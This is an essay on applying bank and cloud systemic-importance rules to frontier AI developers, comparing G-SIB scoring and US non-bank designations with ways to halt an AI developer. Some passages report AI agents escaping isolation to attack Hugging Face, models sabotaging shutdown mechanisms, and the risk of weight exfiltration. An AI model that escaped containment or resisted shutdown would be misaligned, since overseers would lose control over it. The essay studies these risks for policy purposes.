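# Systemic-importance rules from banking and cloud services applied to frontier AI

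## What makes a firm systemically important, and what it means to stop an AI developer

A firm is systemically important to the degree that its failure or interruption would harm many others beyond its owners and customers. The idea comes from banking. Banks lend to one another and settle one another's payments, so the collapse of a large one can ruin firms that never dealt with it. In 2008 the US government rescued the insurer AIG and the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac because it feared such damage. Since then, regulators have named particular firms and put them under stricter rules, which is known as designation. More recently, the EU and the UK have begun to supervise the cloud companies that finance depends on. Some people now propose similar treatment for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models.

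Size and systemic importance usually go together, but a firm can also matter because of its place in one market or because other firms would fail with it. For this reason, Marc Labonte's briefing for the US Congress, *"Too Big to Fail" Financial Institutions* (Congressional Research Service, 2024), calls "too interconnected to fail" the more apt phrase. The EU's AI Act uses the similar term "systemic risk", but presumes such a risk in any general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh object in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2026) that this threshold tracks how capable a model is and not how deeply institutions have built it into their work. It can exclude a small system inside critical infrastructure and include an enormous model that few organisations use. The financial meaning, which concerns how losses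 spread from one institution to the next, is the relevant one for stopping an AI developer.

### Why lenders' expectations matter

Suppose lenders want 4% a year from a borrower who is certain to repay. A bank has a 2% chance of failing within the year, and if it fails, its lenders get half their money back. They expect to lose $1 on every $100, so they charge about 5%. If the bank grows until lenders believe the government would repay them rather than let it collapse, they charge 4%. On $500 billion of borrowing, the bank then saves about $5 billion a year.

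Lenders' expectation of a rescue also encourages the bank to take more risk. Suppose it can switch to riskier loans that earn $3 billion more a year but double its chance of failing. If its lenders expected to bear the loss, they would charge another percentage point of interest, which would cost the bank $5 billion, so it would not switch. Because they expect a rescue, they charge nothing extra, and the bank makes the riskier loans.

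Such a bank is too big to fail, meaning that people expect a rescue because its collapse would cost the public more than the rescue. Its riskier lending is an example of moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss. How much of the cheap borrowing remains is disputed. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government, built 42 statistical models of what banks pay to borrow. Large banks could borrow more cheaply than small ones during the crisis, but most of the models showed that they no longer could, the office reported in *Ending Too Big to Fail* (2016).

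A government cannot end the problem by promising never to rescue anyone because, as Labonte points out, today's officials cannot bind tomorrow's, and lenders know it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring frontier AI, extends the point beyond banks and argues that no government can credibly commit to letting a critical sector of the economy fail. The rules that followed 2008 therefore try to make a firm's failure less damaging, so that a government could let it happen. One drawback of designation is that investors may read a list of important firms as a list of firms that the government will save.

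### Three events that go by the name of stopping

The company may run out of money. Investors withdraw, it can't pay for its computing, and a court or a buyer takes over what remains, including the models. These are files that another company can run, so financial failure need not stop any AI system. But the risk of failure can make a system less safe beforehand. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* draws on an economic model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which firms can go bankrupt from either accident costs or poor profits. Where poor profits are the greater threat, firms take less care than they should. Evans and Gilpatric had pollution in mind, and a safer AI product might also sell better, which would weaken this effect.

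In a loss of service, the company stays solvent but customers can no longer reach its models, as happened to users of two Anthropic models in June 2026 after a US government order. People who rely on the service for daily work notice within minutes. Research inside the company may continue as before, because withdrawing a product does not by itself interrupt internal work.

An internal halt stops a developer's training and internal use of models. Internal use means a developer's use of its own models, including unreleased ones, for research and engineering. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) also counts released models that staff run with extra access or weaker safety filters. Developers typically use their strongest models internally for weeks or months before the public sees them. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six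 months. Anthropic began using an early version of its Mythos Preview model internally on 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April.

Of the three events, the internal halt matters most when the danger is a runaway system or a misaligned one, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control as advanced AI systems operating outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. Delaney and colleagues explain why this could start inside the company. Internal models often have access to training infrastructure, safety tests, security controls and model weights (the files that make up a trained model), and few outsiders can see what they do with it. A misbehaving model could sabotage the training of its successors or copy its own weights out of the company. *Internal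 Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) argues that internal use also affects everything the public gets, because companies use their best systems to build the next ones.

A product recall would have done little to stop an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability internally, with reduced safeguards. Some 1,200 AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with software tools) were supposed to work in isolation from one another. They found a way to communicate and broke out to the open internet, and 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Switching off ChatGPT would have cut off its users but left the agents running.

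An internal halt has to come early. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) rates shutting down AI systems as relatively straightforward while they remain in datacentres. Once a system has spread across personal computers, it is unclear whether anybody could shut it down. A capable model might also resist. Perez reviews experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs in order to finish a task. But a model can act only through the ordinary software that turns its output into actions, and an operator can still revoke a password or cut a connection. Banking rules don't help with that engineering problem, but they do bear on whether anyone would give the order to halt.

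An order to halt a developer's internal work could still disrupt service to the public, even though the models customers use are already trained. If the dangerous model is also on sale, the order has to cover both its internal use and its sale. Investors also pay for the next model as much as for the present one, so a long halt to training could cause the developer to fail financially and its customers to lose service.

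### From dependence to weak control

The more an economy relies on an AI developer, the more damage stopping that developer would do, and the less people believe that a government would order it. A developer that does not expect the order has less reason to heed the government beforehand. A developer is stoppable if a public authority can halt it quickly and with little enough damage that people believe the threat.

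Sparing an AI developer closely resembles rescuing a bank, but the problem is worse because officials can spare a developer by doing nothing, while a bank rescue requires them to find money and defend the decision.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how reliance on AI could build up. Firms that let AI guide their decisions outpace firms that don't, so the rest follow. AI-run operations then move so fast that only more AI can keep up, and people lose the skills they would need to take the work back. Eventually, removing AI from essential infrastructure would risk collapse, which makes shutting it off prohibitively harmful. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about AI built into power grids, communications and the global financial system, where a shutdown might disrupt civilisation. Both papers argue about where the trend leads but don't measure how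 far it has gone.

The trend is also not inevitable. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that an organisation can keep the legal authority and physical access to switch a system off and still find it hard to do so because it has no workable alternative. They add that independent fallbacks, staff who still know the work and tested procedures for switching over all make this easier. Their test is whether people can reverse the delegation in practice. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. A government that could not bear the consequences of its own order to stop a developer has lost some control, even if the developer's models behave perfectly.

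OpenAI announced in late September 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and that 2.5 million businesses used its products, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). The user count is probably too high. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* reports that, by OpenAI's own study, people with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once. The count also measures reach more than dependence, since a person who can switch to a rival chatbot loses only a few hours. Regulators use the term substitutability for how quickly and fully customers could replace a firm's service with another. The number of businesses is a closer measure of this, but it doesn't show how many of them could carry on without OpenAI. Rivals are also substitutes only while they keep operating, so if the reason for stopping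 one developer applied to all of them, customers would have nothing to switch to.

Invented numbers can illustrate the effect of making it cheaper to stop an AI system. Suppose officials see a 2% chance that a system will cause a $10 trillion disaster, and that halting it in time would prevent the disaster entirely.

No preparation: 2% × $10 trillion = $200 billion of expected damage, a stop costs $500 billion, so the government lets the system run.

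Tested fallbacks: 2% × $10 trillion = $200 billion of expected damage, a stop costs $100 billion, so the government orders it.

A stop is worth its cost when the probability of damage exceeds the cost of the stop divided by the damage. Preparation lowers that threshold from 5% to 1%. A developer facing an unprepared government could therefore run any risk below 5% with little fear of being ordered to stop. This room to take risks corresponds to the bank's cheap loans.

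This calculation assumes that the stop works. If copies of the system run elsewhere and the halt removes only half the danger, the expected damage averted drops to $100 billion, and even the prepared government only breaks even. An order that halts only the customer service averts nothing if the danger lies in internal use. The lower threshold also has a drawback, because 99 in 100 stops ordered at a 1% risk would turn out to have been unnecessary. Perez therefore wants any design to weigh the risk of stopping too much as well as the risk of stopping too little. Real officials will have to weigh a disputed probability, not an agreed 2%, against a certain and immediate cost, which is a reason to expect them to hesitate even longer than the calculation suggests.

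The disruption a stop would cause is not the only thing that keeps systems running. Perez examined 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80% of them. Where a stop was possible but absent, either legal authority or technical capacity was missing, depending on the kind of harm. The incidents range from deepfakes and fraud to vehicles and robots, so they don't test the dependence argument directly, but they mean that even a stop that caused little disruption would achieve little if nobody had the power to order it.

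### What each case contributes

Four cases concern financial failure. The list of global systemically important banks uses the best-developed method of measuring importance. The four American non-bank firms that regulators designated as systemically important after 2008 show how hard it is to keep a designation in force outside banking. Living wills, the plans in which banks set out how they could fail without a rescue, are the closest model for a shutdown plan. The rescues of March 2023 show what officials did when banks failed.

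The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) and the UK's critical third parties regime offer two ways to supervise a technology supplier whose loss of service would affect many firms. The June 2026 order against Anthropic is a real example of a stop, and its course and cost are on record. Existing AI law already gives authorities powers over models and their withdrawal. The debate over bailouts and designation shows what governments and their critics would do with a developer that had become too big to fail.

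## The list of global systemically important banks

Every November the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates rules among the financial authorities of the major economies, publishes a list of the banks whose failure would do the widest damage. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, designs the method for scoring the banks. According to the FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025), the first list was published in November 2011 as part of a package to address systemic risk and moral hazard. A listed bank must fund more of its business with shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before lenders lose anything, and the requirement rises with the bank's score.

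### From 13 figures to one score

The Basel Committee starts with a sample of the world's 75 largest banks, the banks on the previous year's list, and any others that national supervisors add. Each bank reports 13 figures about its business. Under the committee's method text, *Global systemically important banks*, these figures fall into five equally weighted categories.

| Category | What the bank reports | Why it matters in a failure |
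|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures, such as loans and investments | Other banks cannot quickly take over a large bank's work |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and debts outside its home country | Authorities in several countries have to coordinate |
| Interconnectedness | Lending to and borrowing from financial firms; securities it has issued | Its losses spread to firms that hold its debts |
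| Substitutability | Securities it keeps for customers, payments, underwriting, trading volume | Customers must find the same service elsewhere |
| Complexity | Derivatives, assets without a market price, securities for trading or sale | Winding it down takes longer and costs more |

The Committee divides each of a bank's figures by the total for the whole sample and writes the share in basis points (hundredths of a percent), so 3% becomes 300. It averages the shares within each category, then averages the five category scores and rounds the result. The shares in a category count equally except in substitutability, where custody and payments count for a third each and underwriting and trading volume for a sixth each.

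A hypothetical bank with 4% of the sample's size, 3% of its cross-border activity, 3% of its interconnectedness, 5% of its substitutability and 2% of its complexity would have category scores of 400, 300, 300, 500 and 200, which average 340. It would be a very large bank, since 4% of size means exposures of about €4.5 trillion, based on the end-2024 totals in the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*.

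A bank joins the list at 130 points. The Committee sorts listed banks into buckets 100 points wide, each with its own extra capital requirement. The requirement is a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones. The invented bank, with 340 points, falls in bucket 3 and needs an extra 2%, which would be $20 billion if its risk-weighted assets were $1 trillion.

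The FSB published its latest list on 25 November 2026. Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China’s Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026) reports that it has the same 29 banks as the year before. 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026) lists most of them by bucket.

| Bucket | Score | Extra capital | Banks, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
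| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, ICBC |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China, Barclays, China Construction Bank, Crédit Agricole, Goldman Sachs, UBS |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 banks, including Deutsche Bank, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo |

Only two banks changed buckets, as BNP Paribas rose to bucket 3 and Japan's MUFG fell to bucket 1. The FSB attributed such changes mainly to shifts in the banks' business, with complexity affecting scores the most.

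Supervisors can override the calculated result, but the Committee expects them to do so rarely and to document their reasons. A supervisor needs a stronger case to lower the requirement for a bank from its own country than to raise it, and the reverse is true for foreign supervisors.

### What the score leaves out

The score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do. The Committee deliberately excludes the likelihood of failure, which the extra capital then reduces. Suppose an ordinary bank's failure would cost the public $100 billion and has a 1% chance of happening, so the expected loss is $1 billion. If a listed bank's failure would cost $400 billion, its chance of failing has to drop to 0.25% to bring the expected loss down to $1 billion.

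In the earlier calculation about halting an AI system, the Basel score would correspond to the $500 billion cost of a stop. It would leave out the 2% chance of disaster and, at least for banks, preparation for failure. Supervisors may not adjust a bank's score because its home country is good at winding banks down, though they can, outside the score, require more capital from a bank that lacks a credible plan for its own failure. A similar score for AI developers would treat a company whose customers had tested fallbacks the same as one whose customers had none, unless somebody measured the fallbacks separately.

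The Committee also capped the substitutability score at 500, after finding in 2013 that the category was raising the scores of banks that dominate payments, underwriting and custody by more than it had intended. The invented bank is exactly at the cap, so if its share rose from 5% to 9%, its total would stay at 340 instead of rising to 420. A bank that was at the cap and scored zero in every other category would have a total of 100, and only a supervisor's judgement could put it on the list, however hard its one service was to replace.

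The scores are shares, so they do not change when the whole industry grows. The Committee fixed the cut-offs at the end of 2012. The sample's total exposures grew from €66 trillion at the end of 2013 to €112 trillion at the end of 2024, so a bank that grew by 69% over that period kept the same size score. This may be tolerable in banking, but it would be a serious flaw for AI, because the worry is that the whole economy comes to depend on a few developers. If every developer's business grew tenfold, their scores would not change.

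The process is also slow. BNP Paribas (2026) announced that its new place in bucket 3 is based on data from 31 December 2025 and that the 2% requirement applies from 1 January 2028. The requirement therefore takes effect two years after the measurement, and an AI developer could replace its models several times in that period. Changes to the method take similarly long. The Basel Committee's *SCO40 Global systemically important banks* (2023), an amended version with a revised review process, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

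### Why the top bucket is empty

A bank's capital requirement rises by half a percentage point of risk-weighted assets with each step from bucket 1 to bucket 4, and by a full percentage point from bucket 4 to bucket 5. A bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets would therefore need another $10 billion of shareholders' equity if its score rose from 529 to 530. If a bank reaches bucket 5, the Committee adds another bucket above it with a still higher requirement, so a bank that keeps growing can always face a further increase.

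The Committee raises banks' capital requirements as they grow but does not forbid growth. Shrinking to reach a lower bucket is also expensive. The invented bank would need to lose 11 points to reach bucket 2, and doing so through size alone would mean shedding about €620 billion of exposures, nearly 14% of its total. This would lower its capital requirement by $5 billion. The Congressional Research Service notes that the largest American banks have kept growing since the post-2008 rules took effect, which is unsurprising given these incentives. Bucket 5 may be empty because the jump in the requirement deters banks, or only because a bank's share of a growing world total rises slowly.

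### The American surcharge

The United States also applies a second formula, and the 2026 dispute over it concerns the problem of growth. According to the Federal Reserve's March proposal, *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), Method 1 closely follows Basel's formula and decides which banks are on the American list. Method 2 replaces substitutability with a measure of short-term wholesale funding, which is money borrowed for short periods from large investors who can withdraw it quickly in a panic. It also multiplies most of the bank's figures by fixed numbers instead of dividing them by a world total. The bank must meet the higher of the two surcharges.

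Because the multipliers are fixed, a bank's score rises even when the bank grows only as fast as the economy. The Financial Services Forum, the trade group of the largest American banks, complains in *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal* (2026) that the Federal Reserve recognised this in 2015 and promised to re-examine the method periodically, but did not do so until 2026. The Federal Reserve's proposal would cut the multipliers by a factor of 1.2 and then tie them to economic growth, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). The surcharge would move in steps of a tenth of a percentage point instead of half a point. The average American surcharge would fall from 2.7% to 2.3%, according to Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework*. Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, responded that capital requirements for these banks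 should go up.

Banks also disagree with one another over the formula. Today the Federal Reserve divides a bank's short-term funding by its risk-weighted assets, then multiplies by 350. A bank with $400 billion of such funding and $1,600 billion of risk-weighted assets would score 87.5, while a bank with $200 billion and $400 billion would score 175. The proposal drops the division, so the larger bank would score twice as much as the smaller one. Volkova (2026) reports in *Clash of titans* that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America raised concerns about the change, while Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley backed it. Rival AI developers would have just as much reason to argue over how a regulator counted users or computing power.

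The Federal Reserve also wants yearly averages for some figures that banks report for a single date, because a bank can shrink shortly before that date and grow back afterwards.

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, testified on 1 December 2026 that the rule should be final shortly but gave no date, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. The next day, Walker (2026) reported in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* that six American banks face a higher surcharge under US rules than under Basel, and that the gap has never been wider.

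### Measuring what lenders expect

These rules are partly meant to stop lenders from counting on a rescue. Nobody can observe that expectation directly, so economists infer it from prices. The International Monetary Fund used three methods in its *Global Financial Stability Report* of April 2014. The first compared the interest that important banks and other banks paid on their bonds, allowing for other differences between them. The second used share prices to estimate each bank's risk, calculated what insurance against its default should cost, and compared that with the market price. The third took the amount by which rating agencies raised banks' ratings for likely government support and converted it into interest saved. The estimated benefit to banks in 2011 and 2012 varied widely with the method, from about $15 billion to $70 billion a year in the United States and from about $90 billion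 to $300 billion in the euro area.

*The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, by Antje Berndt, Darrell Duffie and Yichao Zhu, compares what lenders charged the largest American banks before and after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008. The economists used share prices and debts to estimate how far each bank was from insolvency, and found that lenders charged much more after the collapse to banks at the same estimated distance. They infer that when a large bank gets into trouble, creditors now think a rescue is much less likely and expect to lose much more.

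That inference depends on how likely one assumes a rescue was before 2008, because the prices show that the chance fell but not how high it was to begin with. Lenders may also have underestimated how dangerous banks were before the crisis, in which case they would have charged more afterwards even if they expected as many rescues as ever. The Government Accountability Office's comparison of large and small banks partly avoids this second problem, since a lesson about banks in general would raise costs for both. In most of its models, the large banks' advantage had also gone.

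The FSB concluded in a 2021 evaluation of the reforms that indicators of systemic risk and moral hazard had moved in the right direction but that gaps remained. These results concern the whole set of reforms, including the rules on capital and on winding banks down, so they can't show what the list achieved by itself.

It is harder to say whether the advantage returned after 2023. In March of that year, American authorities guaranteed all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, including those above the insured limit. The evaluations by the Government Accountability Office and the FSB came too early to show how lenders reacted. Comparisons between large and small banks could also mislead. If depositors concluded that the government would protect them at smaller banks too, the large banks' advantage would shrink even as total expected government support grew. Bond prices may not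 reflect the change at all, because the authorities protected depositors at the two banks but let bondholders take losses.

### Whether the list advertises a guarantee

American officials take seriously the objection that investors may read designation as a promise of rescue. According to the Congressional Research Service, the federal government recognises that some firms pose systemic risk but names none as too big to fail, because it does not want to imply that it would help them. The difference is small enough that lenders may ignore it and expect a rescue anyway.

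Some evidence supports the objection. Sebastian Moenninghoff, Steven Ongena and Axel Wieandt, in *The perennial challenge to counter Too-Big-to-Fail in banking* (2015), studied how bank shares moved when regulators announced the new international rules. The rules lowered the value of the banks they covered, but officially naming the banks recovered part of that loss, so investors seem to have seen something valuable in being on the list. Share prices also reflect other things, such as relief that an uncertain matter has been settled, so the size of the rise does not measure the guarantee.

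However, the list did not create the expectation of rescue. The American rescues of 2008 came three years before the first list, and Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank were not on it. The Basel Committee also publishes the banks' figures and the totals it divides them by, so lenders could work out nearly the same list even if the official one were secret.

Banks may benefit from a guarantee even though they lobby against the surcharge. A bank that lenders consider too big to fail can borrow cheaply however the surcharge is calculated, and would prefer to do so without holding the extra capital.

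The answer to the objection is that listed banks carry an extra burden. They must hold more capital, as well as loss-absorbing capacity, meaning debt and shares that can cover losses in a failure. The Federal Reserve proposes to reduce this burden on average while keeping the list, which weakens that answer, though a surcharge of 2.3% is still significant. A government that named AI developers as systemically important but asked them only for a yearly report would give investors the signal and get little protection in return.

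Copying the bank surcharge would not fix this. Extra capital makes a developer less likely to go bankrupt, but it does not help customers change suppliers or make an order to halt quicker to carry out, and a richer developer might be better able to fight the order in court. Rules for frontier AI could still borrow the principle that a company's duties get heavier the more disruptive it would be to stop the company, provided that the duties themselves reduce this disruption.

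### Which of the five measures an AI developer could report

Size is the easiest criterion to apply to AI developers. A developer bills its business customers, so it already knows its revenue, how many firms pay for its models and how much text those models process for them. These figures measure size better than weekly users do. Cross-border activity is nearly as easy to measure, because billing records also show where the customers are. It matters for a similar reason as in banking. If one government halted a developer, customers in many other countries would lose the service without their governments having a say.

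A regulator could only partly measure how interconnected an AI developer is. When one bank lends to another, both keep a record of the loan. A developer knows who buys from it directly, but not necessarily which hospitals or payment firms use a product another company has built on its model. To find out, the regulator would have to ask the developer's customers, and then their customers.

Market share can stand in for substitutability, as it does in the Basel Committee's method. The Committee reasons that the larger a bank's share of a line of business, the more trouble its customers have finding the same service elsewhere. For AI, market share could overstate or understate the difficulty of switching. A customer of the largest developer might switch within an hour if its software already works with several models, while a customer of a tiny developer might need months to rebuild and retest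 a medical system. The useful figure is the time a customer needs to move its work to another supplier, which the customer can learn only by trying.

Basel's complexity indicators, such as the size of a bank's derivatives book, stand in for the time and cost of winding the bank down. AI developers have no large derivatives book, and nobody can yet measure an equivalent for them. The equivalent would be the time it takes to find and halt every running copy of a model, including agents started by the developer's own staff. The number of datacentres would not measure this. After the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, OpenAI took four days to trace the attack to its own agents. A developer could find out how long a full halt takes only by carrying one out as a drill.

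All five measures concern what outsiders would lose, so a developer's internal use of its models would barely affect its score. A developer that sold nothing and ran its most capable model only in its own laboratories would score close to zero. A bank with no customers would also score close to zero, but its failure would hurt hardly anyone, whereas the developer's model could still do great harm.

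## The four American non-bank firms designated after 2008

The bank surcharge does not cover firms such as AIG, the insurer that the US government rescued in 2008. Congress responded in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, which created the Financial Stability Oversight Council and let it place non-bank financial companies under the Federal Reserve's supervision. The Council designated four companies in 2013 and 2014, but none was still designated by the end of 2018. Because AI developers are not banks either, these cases are the closest American precedent for designating them.

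### The power to designate

The Treasury Secretary chairs the Council, and most of its ten voting members head federal financial regulators. Under the U.S. Code, the Council can designate a company on either of two grounds. Under the distress test, it can do so if serious financial trouble at the company could threaten the financial stability of the United States. Under the activities test, it can do so if the company's size, concentration, interconnectedness or mix of business could pose that threat. Designation requires the votes of at least two-thirds of the voting members (seven when all ten seats are filled), including the chair. Releasing a company requires the same majority, so the Treasury Secretary can block either decision. The Council must review each designation at least once a year.

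In its 2012 guidance, the Council described three ways one company's trouble could spread. Its lenders could lose money, it might have to sell assets in a hurry and push down prices for everyone holding similar ones, or its customers might lose a service they could not easily get elsewhere. Economic dependence on an AI developer mostly creates the third risk. The Council relied mainly on the lending and asset-sale arguments for GE Capital and entirely on them for MetLife, so neither designation depended on the lost-service argument a regulator would need for an AI developer.

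An AI developer would not qualify under present law because at least 85% of a company's revenue or assets must come from or relate to financial activities, as the federal judge Rosemary Collyer explained in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016). The Council may look for risks that arise outside finance, and it has a working group on AI, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of its July meeting. But Congress would have to pass a new law before anyone could designate an AI developer in this way, and some proposals would create a separate council for technology companies.

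### How the four firms got out

| Company | Main business | Designated | Released | Means of release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | Insurance | July 2013 | September 2017 | Council vote |
| GE Capital | Lending | July 2013 | June 2016 | Council vote, after the company had shrunk by more than half |
| Prudential | Insurance | September 2013 | October 2018 | Council vote |
| MetLife | Insurance | December 2014 | March 2016 | Court ruling |

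GE Capital was the lending arm of the industrial company General Electric. In 2013 it financed 57 million American consumers and had issued $43 billion of commercial paper, which is short-term debt that companies sell to investors. Money market funds held much of this paper, and their investors expect each $1 share to stay worth $1. The Council feared that a default by GE Capital would push shares below $1 and start a run on the funds, cutting off money that banks also rely on.

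By 2016 GE Capital had sold about $272 billion of assets and cut its short-term funding from $98 billion to $14 billion. Money market funds no longer held its paper, and General Electric had guaranteed most of its remaining debt. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (2016) concluded that trouble at the company could no longer threaten the financial system. Of the four firms, only GE Capital had clearly changed by the time it was released, and it was designated and released under the same president.

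It is less certain whether designation caused the change. The four reasons General Electric gave for the sales included good prices and a less favourable market for lenders that depend on short-term funding, but not designation. However, the company began discussing with regulators in early 2015 how its plans might reduce the risk it posed, and it asked to be released from designation as soon as most of the sales were complete. Designation therefore probably added to the pressure to shrink.

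Much of the lending moved to other owners. The largest transaction made Synchrony, a consumer lender with $87 billion of assets, a separate company. An AI developer that followed this example would sell off the services that other firms depend on, which could make the rest of the company less disruptive to halt. It might also keep its most capable models and continue using them internally, outside the designation.

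The AIG case was more political. All members of the Council voted to designate the company in 2013. In September 2017, under a new president and a new Treasury Secretary, the Council voted six to three to release it. Dechert's *And Then There Was One* (2017) lists the votes. President Obama had appointed the three opponents, who headed the agencies for bank deposit insurance, consumer finance and housing finance. He had also appointed Janet Yellen, the Federal Reserve's chair, who voted for release, so the split did not simply follow party lines.

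The count in the vote to free AIG from federal oversight was disputed. The Financial Stability Oversight Council's minutes record that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission had recused himself. Six votes were two-thirds of the nine members who took part, but not of all ten. Regulators disagreed over whether the vote was legal, according to Fox Business' *Regulators Disagreed Sharply on Freeing AIG of Federal Oversight*. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy group, argued that AIG was much smaller than in 2008 but not fundamentally different from the company the Council had designated in 2013. One Council member took the opposite view in the Council's published statements, writing that singling out companies in a competitive industry does not work and may keep alive the belief that they are too big to fail.

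Prudential was the last company still designated, and the Council released it a year later. The Congressional Research Service attributes the four releases to business changes, court decisions and a new philosophy among the Council's leaders.

### The MetLife judgment

In July 2013 the Council told MetLife that it was considering designating the company, after two rounds of screening that MetLife had not known about. Over the next 17 months, staff met MetLife's representatives 12 times and the company submitted more than 21,000 pages. The Council then voted nine to one for designation. MetLife sued, and Judge Collyer cancelled the designation on 30 March 2016. A court may do this only if the decision was "arbitrary and capricious", a standard that usually favours the government.

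Much of the MetLife case concerned whether the Council had to estimate the company's likelihood of distress. The Council's 2012 guidance had grouped its evidence into six categories. It would use size, substitutability and interconnectedness to judge how far a company's trouble might spread, and borrowing, reliance on short-term funding and the strictness of existing supervision to judge how vulnerable the company was to trouble. For MetLife, the Council used all six to judge only how far trouble might spread. It declined to estimate how likely trouble was, arguing that requiring an estimate would set too high a bar and give a false impression of precision. Collyer ruled that the Council had committed itself to making an estimate and could not abandon that commitment without admitting and explaining the change. She did not rule that the Dodd-Frank Act itself requires an estimate.

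She also found that the Council had not shown how badly MetLife's distress would hurt the economy. It added up what other firms had at stake, such as $30.6 billion of securities whose holders "could sustain losses", but did not estimate how much they would lose. It also refused to subtract $48.7 billion of collateral, which lenders could seize if MetLife did not pay. A lender owed $100 and holding $90 of collateral can lose about $10, but the Council would have counted $100. The Council replied that lenders would sell the collateral they seized and push down prices, but Collyer pointed out that it had not calculated that damage either.

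Finally, the Council had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. The Supreme Court had held in *Michigan v. EPA*, a 2015 case about power plants, that an agency told to regulate where "appropriate" cannot ignore cost. The Dodd-Frank Act tells the Council to consider any other "risk-related" factors that it thinks appropriate. Collyer held that cost is one of them, because billions of dollars in new expenses could weaken MetLife and make distress more likely. The Council objected that other parts of the Act mention costs explicitly while this part does not, and that nobody could know the cost until the Federal Reserve had written its rules. She answered that the Council had called cost irrelevant rather than postponing the question.

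The government appealed, as the law firm Morgan Lewis (2016) reported, but MetLife never returned to the list.

### How an AI company could use the ruling

Collyer's opinion came from a district court, so other courts do not have to follow it. But a designated AI company could make the same arguments, often with stronger facts than MetLife had.

The Basel Committee deliberately leaves the likelihood of failure out of its bank scores. An American regulator could do the same for AI developers unless it had promised to assess that likelihood. If its rules required an estimate, officials would have to assign a probability to an event with almost no precedent, and the developer's lawyers would challenge whatever figure they chose. Officials would also have to estimate what a halt in service would cost customers, including those who use the developer's models only through other companies' products.

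The cost question would be harder still, because the answer depends almost entirely on how likely a developer is to be halted, which nobody knows. Suppose the duties that come with designation cost the developer $2 billion a year and would reduce the damage of a halt from $500 billion to $100 billion. If the chance of a halt is 1% a year, the duties save $4 billion a year on average and are worth their cost. If the chance is 0.1%, they save only $400 million a year, which is less than they cost.

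This calculation can also become circular. Officials who would never dare to halt an unprepared developer could put the chance of a halt near zero and decide that preparation is not worth its cost, even though the lack of preparation is why they would not halt it. A sound estimate would start from how often a government would halt a prepared developer, and would include the disasters those halts might avert. Congress could remove much of the uncertainty by specifying in law whether the regulator must estimate likelihood and which costs and benefits count.

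### The rules that never arrived

Designation was supposed to bring stricter requirements, including holding more capital, limiting borrowing, keeping enough cash to survive a crisis, and planning for the company's own failure. The Federal Reserve issued standards only for GE Capital, in July 2015, less than a year before the company was released from designation. The Fed never completed the special capital rules for designated non-banks as a group. The Congressional Research Service reports criticism that regulators could not successfully apply rules designed for banks to other kinds of business.

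Regulators would need different rules to keep insurers out of serious trouble than they use for banks. Depositors can withdraw their money at any time, so bank rules make sure that a bank can pay many of them at once. A life insurer collects premiums for decades and makes many of its payments when customers die. While the Council was drafting its 2012 guidance, insurers told it that their industry had traditionally faced very little risk of running short of cash. AIG's near-collapse showed that an insurer can still run into serious trouble.

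AIG was designated for more than four years and Prudential for five, with the public label but without the special capital rules. MetLife had to argue in court about the cost of requirements that did not yet exist. A legislature that wanted to designate AI developers could avoid both problems by writing the duties before designating anyone, starting with those that make a halt less damaging.

The Council's other designations have lasted much longer. In 2012 it designated eight organisations that handle payments or settle trades between financial firms, and all eight still had that status in 2024. One likely reason is that each provides a well-defined service for which regulators could write specific standards. AI developers' services are more varied, but a regulator could write similarly specific duties for those that many customers depend on.

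### Guidance that changes with the government

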